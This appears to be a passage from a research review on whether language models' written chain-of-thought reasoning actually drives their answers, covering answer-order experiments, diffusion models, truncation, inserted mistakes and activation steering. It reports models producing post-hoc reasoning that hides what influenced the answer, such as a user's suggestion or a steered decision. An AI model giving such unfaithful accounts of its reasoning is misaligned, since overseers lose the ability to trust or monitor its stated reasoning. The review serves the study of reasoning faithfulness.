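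LLaDA fixed its answers to MATH-500 at similar points in both studies, although Yu and colleagues emphasize how late it fixes hard answers and Yeom and colleagues emphasize how early. With the answer printed first, LLaDA fixed it at about step 49 on the two easiest levels and between steps 68 and 73 on the other three, or 19% to 29% of the way through. With the answer printed last on a canvas twice as long, LLaDA fixed it 23% of the way through.

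The two teams differ mainly in what they compared these times with. Yu and colleagues compared them with forced left-to-right order, in which LLaDA fixed the answer by about step 14. Yeom and colleagues compared them with the reasoning, most of which came after the answer. Since LLaDA kept one token per step in Yu and colleagues' study, it had filled fewer than a third of its 256 positions when it fixed a typical MATH-500 answer. It had more text to work from than a left-to-right model would, but not a complete solution.

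A similar explanation can reconcile the results on difficulty. As MATH problems got harder, the share of replies in which LLaDA fixed the answer before the median reasoning token rose from 36.4% to 92.2%. If hard problems delay the reasoning more than the answer, the answer can come later in absolute terms and still come before most of the reasoning. On ReasonOrderQA, by contrast, much of the supporting text is numbers to copy from the passage, so the model can fill it in confidently before the answer.

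LLaDA's stability on GSM8K may have another cause. Yeom and colleagues suppressed early end-of-text tokens, a setting Yu and colleagues don't list. Without this suppression, 90.8% of LLaDA's GSM8K replies had almost no text before the answer, and accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%, close to the roughly 55% that Yu and colleagues report for both orders. If replies in Yu and colleagues' experiments were similarly short, the order made little difference because there was little reasoning to move. This is only a possibility, since the canvases and prompts differed. It is less likely on ReasonOrderQA, where the model wrote out the numbers it had found.

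### Timing apart from position

The delayed-answer experiment changes only the text available when the model chooses its answer, not the printed layout, and accuracy still rises. This is evidence that the generation effect comes at least partly from when the model chooses, not just from the layout of the prompt or reply. But the size of the gain can't be applied to left-to-right models, because even an early answer in a diffusion model can draw on several passes through the network.

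The benefit may also depend on the task, as it does in left-to-right models. In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested LaViDa, a diffusion model that takes images, on questions about small details in pictures. With one block of 128 positions, the model's preferred answer stopped changing when 89.4% of the positions before the answer were still blank. With blocks of 8, only 1.7% were still blank at that point, but accuracy fell slightly, from 41.9% to 39.8%, partly because fewer replies contained a usable answer. Among replies with a usable answer, accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

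No experiment here changes the answer's position on the page while keeping the step at which the model finalizes it constant. Yu and colleagues changed the printed order but did not control when the model finalized the answer, so their results can't show how much position matters by itself. Researchers could test this with a diffusion model by delaying the answer until the same step in both layouts.

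## What a change of order shows about whether reasoning is used

When a left-to-right model answers first, the explanation that follows can't have affected the answer. If accuracy is lower than when the model reasons first, that is good evidence that the model "uses its reasoning" in some senses of the phrase, but not in all of them.

### Four claims about written reasoning

Suppose a model reasons first on the melon problem, writes that 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons, subtracts 10 and answers 11.

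| Claim | What it means for the melon problem | What comparing the two orders can show |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | The model solves more problems like this one when it reasons first. | The size of the benefit |
| Dependence | Without the written reasoning, the model would have given a different answer. | That this holds for at least some questions |
| Content | The model answered 11 because it had written 21 and subtracted 10. | Little by itself |
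| Faithfulness | The written steps describe how the network reached 11. | Nothing direct |

Even the average benefit is only approximate, because the exemplars may help more in one layout than in the other.

An answer can depend on written reasoning without depending on its content. Some newer models become more accurate when meaningless filler precedes the answer, so the benefit of reasoning may come from the extra tokens. Reasoning whose content does lead to the answer can still fail to explain it faithfully. In the replies that Gupta and colleagues searched, models argued for a wrong option suggested by the user without mentioning the suggestion. Those arguments may well have led to the answers, but the suggestion prompted them.

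### How many answers must have changed

LaMDA solved 6.1% of GSM8K problems when it answered first and 14.3% when it reasoned first. Let g be the percentage of problems it solved only when it reasoned first, and l the percentage it solved only when it answered first. Problems that it solved both ways cancel out of the difference:

g − l = 14.3 − 6.1 = 8.2

Putting the reasoning first raised LaMDA's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from 6.1% to 14.3%. The change of order affected whether the answer was correct on between 8.2% and 20.4% of the 1,319 problems, or about 108 to 269 problems. The lower figure assumes that reasoning first never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The upper figure assumes that it turned every right answer into a wrong one (6.1% of problems) and corrected wrong answers on another 14.3%.

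For any two accuracies a and r in per cent, the lower limit is the difference between them, and the upper limit is the smaller of a + r and 200 − a − r. The table gives these limits for some of the 2022 results.

| Task | Answer-first | Reasoning-first | Correctness differed on at least | Correctness differed on at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.1 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| SVAMP | 30.7 | 36.7 | 6.0 | 67.4 |
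| Sports | 63.0 | 85.8 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| Coin flips | 50.2 | 99.6 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| Last letters | 0.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The limits are tight when either score is close to 0% or 100%, because few gains and losses can then cancel out. On SVAMP the limits are so wide that the two scores are little use for estimating how many answers changed.

A model can also change its answer from one wrong number to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. LaMDA got at least 79.6% of the GSM8K problems wrong in both orders, and any of those answers could have changed this way. The two accuracies are therefore consistent with anywhere from 8.2% to 100% of its answers changing.

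An unchanged answer doesn't rule out dependence on the reasoning either. On coin flips, LaMDA did no better than chance when it answered before reasoning, so about half its answers would have been right by luck. It may therefore have needed its reasoning on nearly all the questions, even though correctness changed on only about half.

Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence. If a model scores 50% in both orders, correctness could differ on every question or on none. Kurtulush and Xie both found that many answers changed even though the scores were nearly equal, so counting the changed answers requires comparing the replies question by question.

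### The case for dependence

Wei and colleagues used their answer-first test to check whether the model "actually depends on the produced chain of thought". The results are good evidence that it often did. The exemplars contained the same reasoning in both orders, yet nearly all of the benefit disappeared when LaMDA had to answer before writing its reasoning. On GSM8K, at least 57% of the right answers LaMDA gave when it reasoned first (8.2 of 14.3 percentage points) were on problems it got wrong when it answered first.

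Their check of LaMDA's reasoning fits this account. In a random sample of 50 correct GSM8K replies, all but one or two had sound reasoning (the main text and the appendix give different counts). If LaMDA's answers had not depended on its reasoning, more of the correct answers would have appeared with bad reasoning. Many errors were also visible in the written reasoning. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the equations and carrying the results forward raised accuracy from 14.3% to 17.8%.

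*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes a theoretical argument about replacing a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. On "maximally serial" tasks, roughly those whose steps can't run in parallel, accuracy then falls to the best level that a transformer, however trained, could reach without the reasoning. Under this theorem, the lost accuracy is due to the content of the reasoning, not just its length.

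The main weakness of this case is that putting the reasoning after the answer removes intermediate results, recalled facts and room for silent computation all at once. The theorem separates them only for tasks that are serial enough, and ordinary school problems may not be. The 57% also describes the right answers as a whole. LaMDA may have been able to solve up to 43% of those problems without reasoning, and the scores don't show which ones.

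### The case for post-hoc reasoning

A model can arrive at its answer before it writes its reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first in the text. The diffusion model LLaDA often fixed its answer before generating most of the reasoning that precedes it. A left-to-right model can't write the answer early, but its internal activity may favour one before it writes the reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the models' activity before the reasoning, in some cases before they had written any of it. Pushing the activity toward the opposite decision flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, so that a reader who saw only the text would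 have had no reason to suspect the change.

This case is strongest for decisions a model can make immediately. A model can't settle early on a correct answer it can't yet work out, and LaMDA could not have worked out most of its last-letter answers in advance. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a difference of this kind between easy and hard questions. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B during their reasoning and forced them to answer. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had reached an answer.

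On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, forced answers matched the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the two methods gained accuracy during the reasoning, where 0 means the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions some of its reasoning seems to have come after it had reached an answer.

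The same model can therefore need its reasoning for one question and, for another, write it after reaching an answer. But an early answer may be a first guess that later reasoning can overturn, so researchers also need to test whether changing the reasoning changes the answer.

### Cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning that averaged four sentences each. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version written by a language model, then had the tested model continue the reasoning from there and answer.

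In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but left 24% in the question, the model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of the table give an area over the curve for each test. This is roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over each place where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

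| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (deduction) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
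| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, although accuracy rose by only 15 points. It changed fewer than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses its reasoning, most clearly on LogiQA, where accuracy rose by one point but the answers were the second most sensitive to changes in the reasoning.

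Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between sensitivity and the gain in accuracy. In their published figures for cutting the reasoning short, the correlation is about 0.7 across all eight tasks, but about −0.1 when AQuA is excluded.

In another test, a language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit probably came from what the reasoning stated and not from information hidden in its exact wording.

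An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that knows the right answer should perhaps reject a faulty argument, although these tests would then count its reasoning as unfaithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, separately checks whether the reasoning agrees with the answer and whether inserting an opposing argument changes the model's position in its reasoning or its answer. Passing both checks shows that the model responds to arguments placed in its reasoning, but its original reasoning could still have left something out.

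### When agreement mostly measures accuracy

Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare models of different sizes: the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning.

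Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the measure on three other families of models. Some small models seemed to ignore their reasoning only because they kept choosing the same letter. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options, asking again without reasoning, and dividing the original measure by the share of questions on which the model repeated its letter. The corrected measure closely tracked accuracy, with a straight-line fit explaining 74% of the variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction.

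When a model is highly accurate, its answers with and without reasoning almost have to agree. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% both with and without reasoning, so correctness could have changed on at most 8% of questions. The same problem would affect a comparison of answer-first and reasoning-first replies, since a strong model may give the same answer in both orders just because both answers are correct.

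### Replacing reasoning with dots or an opposing argument

In the 2026 study of pre-committed answers, Cox and colleagues tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks. For each model and task, they took 50 replies in which the model had reasoned and answered correctly. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer immediately. In a separate test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

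The table averages the results over the five models. The gain comes from a separate comparison on 500 test questions, in which the exemplars for direct answers contained no reasoning.

| Task | Gain from reasoning (points) | Answer changed with dots (%) | Answer changed with opposite reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | +1.2 | 7.2 | 68.0 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 | 6.4 | 32.4 |
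| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| Judging sentences about sport | +9.4 | 24.0 | 35.6 |

One anachronism question is about a soldier at Iwo Jima who speaks into an iPhone. The models rarely needed reasoning to answer such questions, but usually gave the wrong answer when their reasoning supported it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer before reasoning but will abandon it if the reasoning text contradicts it. Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning would not have revealed this, because reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

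On logical deduction, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.4% to 83.2%, so at least 13% of its right answers should have been wrong without it. Yet replacing the model's reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers, probably because the prompts with dots kept the reasoning in their exemplars. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from these exemplars how to approach the task. If so, part of the apparent gain from the model's own reasoning came from the reasoning in the exemplars.

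Evidence from the models' internal activity partly supports this account. The classifier described earlier predicted the final answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and social behaviour, and less well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Pushing the activity towards the opposite answer changed more answers than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Some of the changed replies contained a false fact that fitted the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, while others gave sound reasons and then drew the wrong conclusion. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the choice of the final word directly instead of an earlier decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason, the classifier was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and pushing towards the opposite answer had a negligible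 effect compared with pushing in the unrelated direction.

### Copying the final line

Reasoning often ends by stating the answer, so a model that only copies the last line would appear to depend on the whole text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with worked solutions from GSM8K. Adding errors to the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points. After Garcia removed the sentence stating the final answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

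Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Accuracy fell to zero or close to it for models with about 7 billion parameters. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often, 30% of the time for a 14-billion-parameter Phi model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. These solutions were supplied to the models. In separate tests where models wrote their own reasoning, they committed to an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Models may therefore compute through the steps when they write a solution but still copy the last line when they read one.

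The opposing arguments in Cox and colleagues' study avoid this problem because they don't state the answer.

### Newer tests of individual steps

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered either the reasoning or the instructions while keeping the other fixed. Random numbers in the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a wrong answer suggested in the instructions had almost no effect. On long addition, altering the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, but suggesting a wrong answer lowered it from 78.2% to 22.8%. The model seems to have relied on its written steps for the word problems and made little use of them for addition.

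Bao and colleagues judged significance with McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. A change that produced 39 of each would count as no effect, so the test can miss reasoning that alters many answers without altering average accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at replies where reasoning had made a clear difference. They dropped questions the model got right without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than half. They then made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning to find the sentence that raised its confidence most. On average, this commitment point was nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, compared with 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

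For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, they then changed some of the numbers by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment point and removed everything after it, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they changed 20% of the numbers after that point and left the earlier text intact, 95% stayed the same. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Early steps mattered more, but the comparison is uneven because the model could still read the intact early steps when only later numbers were changed.

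Reasoning can even get in the way of an answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, removed the steps after it, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over its closest rival:

(preference before − preference after) ÷ |preference before| × 100

A positive score means that corrupting the reasoning weakened the model's preference for the right answer. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3. Gemma 2 9B solved 99% of the puzzles but scored −52.5, so its preference for the right answer became stronger after the corruption. That suggests it didn't need the reasoning, although removing the later steps may have contributed to this change as much as the error did.

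*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter test that leaves the text unchanged. The researchers make a version of the question in which one step has a different result, then copy the model's internal activity for that step from that version into the original run. The step passes only if the answer changes to the one the new result implies. The study reports that ordinary text editing overstates how often the answer depends on the written steps.

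### Both tests on the same questions

Changing the order tests whether the model needs to reason before it answers, while corrupting the reasoning tests whether the answer follows the reasoning when it is present. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws a similar distinction between needing a chain of thought and being constrained by it. Separate averages can't show how often the two properties occur together. If 30 of 100 answers change with the order and 30 change with corruption, these could be the same 30 questions or 60 different ones.

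A researcher could run both tests on each question. For example, the model would first answer the melon problem under each order. The researcher would then take the reasoning-first reply, change 21 to 24, delete everything after it and ask for the answer. A reply of 14 would show that the model had used the altered number. A reply of 11 would suggest that it had worked from the question instead or already had the answer. Any other number might only mean that the edit had caused an error.

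| | Corrupting the reasoning changes the answer | Corrupting the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer differs between the two orders** | The model probably needed the reasoning and followed it. | Writing first mattered, but perhaps not because of the altered step. |
| **The answer is the same in both orders** | The model could answer without the reasoning but followed it anyway. | The model probably didn't need the reasoning or rely on it. |

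If both changes alter the answer, and corrupting the reasoning produces the predicted number, that is about the best evidence tests on text can provide that the answer depends on the reasoning, and specifically on its content. The reasoning could still be unfaithful if it omits something that influenced it, such as a user's suggestion.

If an answer changes with the order but stays the same when a reasoning step is corrupted, the model may have benefited from the extra tokens, repaired the error, or relied on a different step. The change in prompt layout may also have affected the answer in a way unrelated to the reasoning. Corrupting other steps and replacing all the reasoning with filler text would help to distinguish these explanations.

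The anachronism results mostly belong in the lower left cell, if we treat replacing the reasoning with dots as a substitute for changing the order. If Cox and colleagues used the same replies for both replacements, the answer stayed the same with dots and changed with opposing reasoning in at least 61% of replies, averaged over the models. A model that behaves this way is vulnerable to errors in its own reasoning, even though it didn't need to write the reasoning to reach its answer.

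When neither change has an effect, the reasoning is probably post-hoc, though it may still be faithful. The same result would occur if the model could reach the answer in two ways, using its reasoning when that reasoning is sound and answering directly when it isn't.

As a baseline for both tests, the researcher should repeat each prompt unchanged, and reword the reasoning without altering its meaning, to see how often the answer changes anyway. The direct answers must also be usable. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares direct accuracy with whether individual steps are necessary, much as the table does, and classes a Kimi model as genuinely dependent on reasoning because it scored 0% when asked for a direct answer. One of the paper's two tasks was to label film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%. Three versions of the prompt gave the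 same result, but a score of zero suggests that the model was failing to give a valid answer rather than that it needed reasoning to judge a review.
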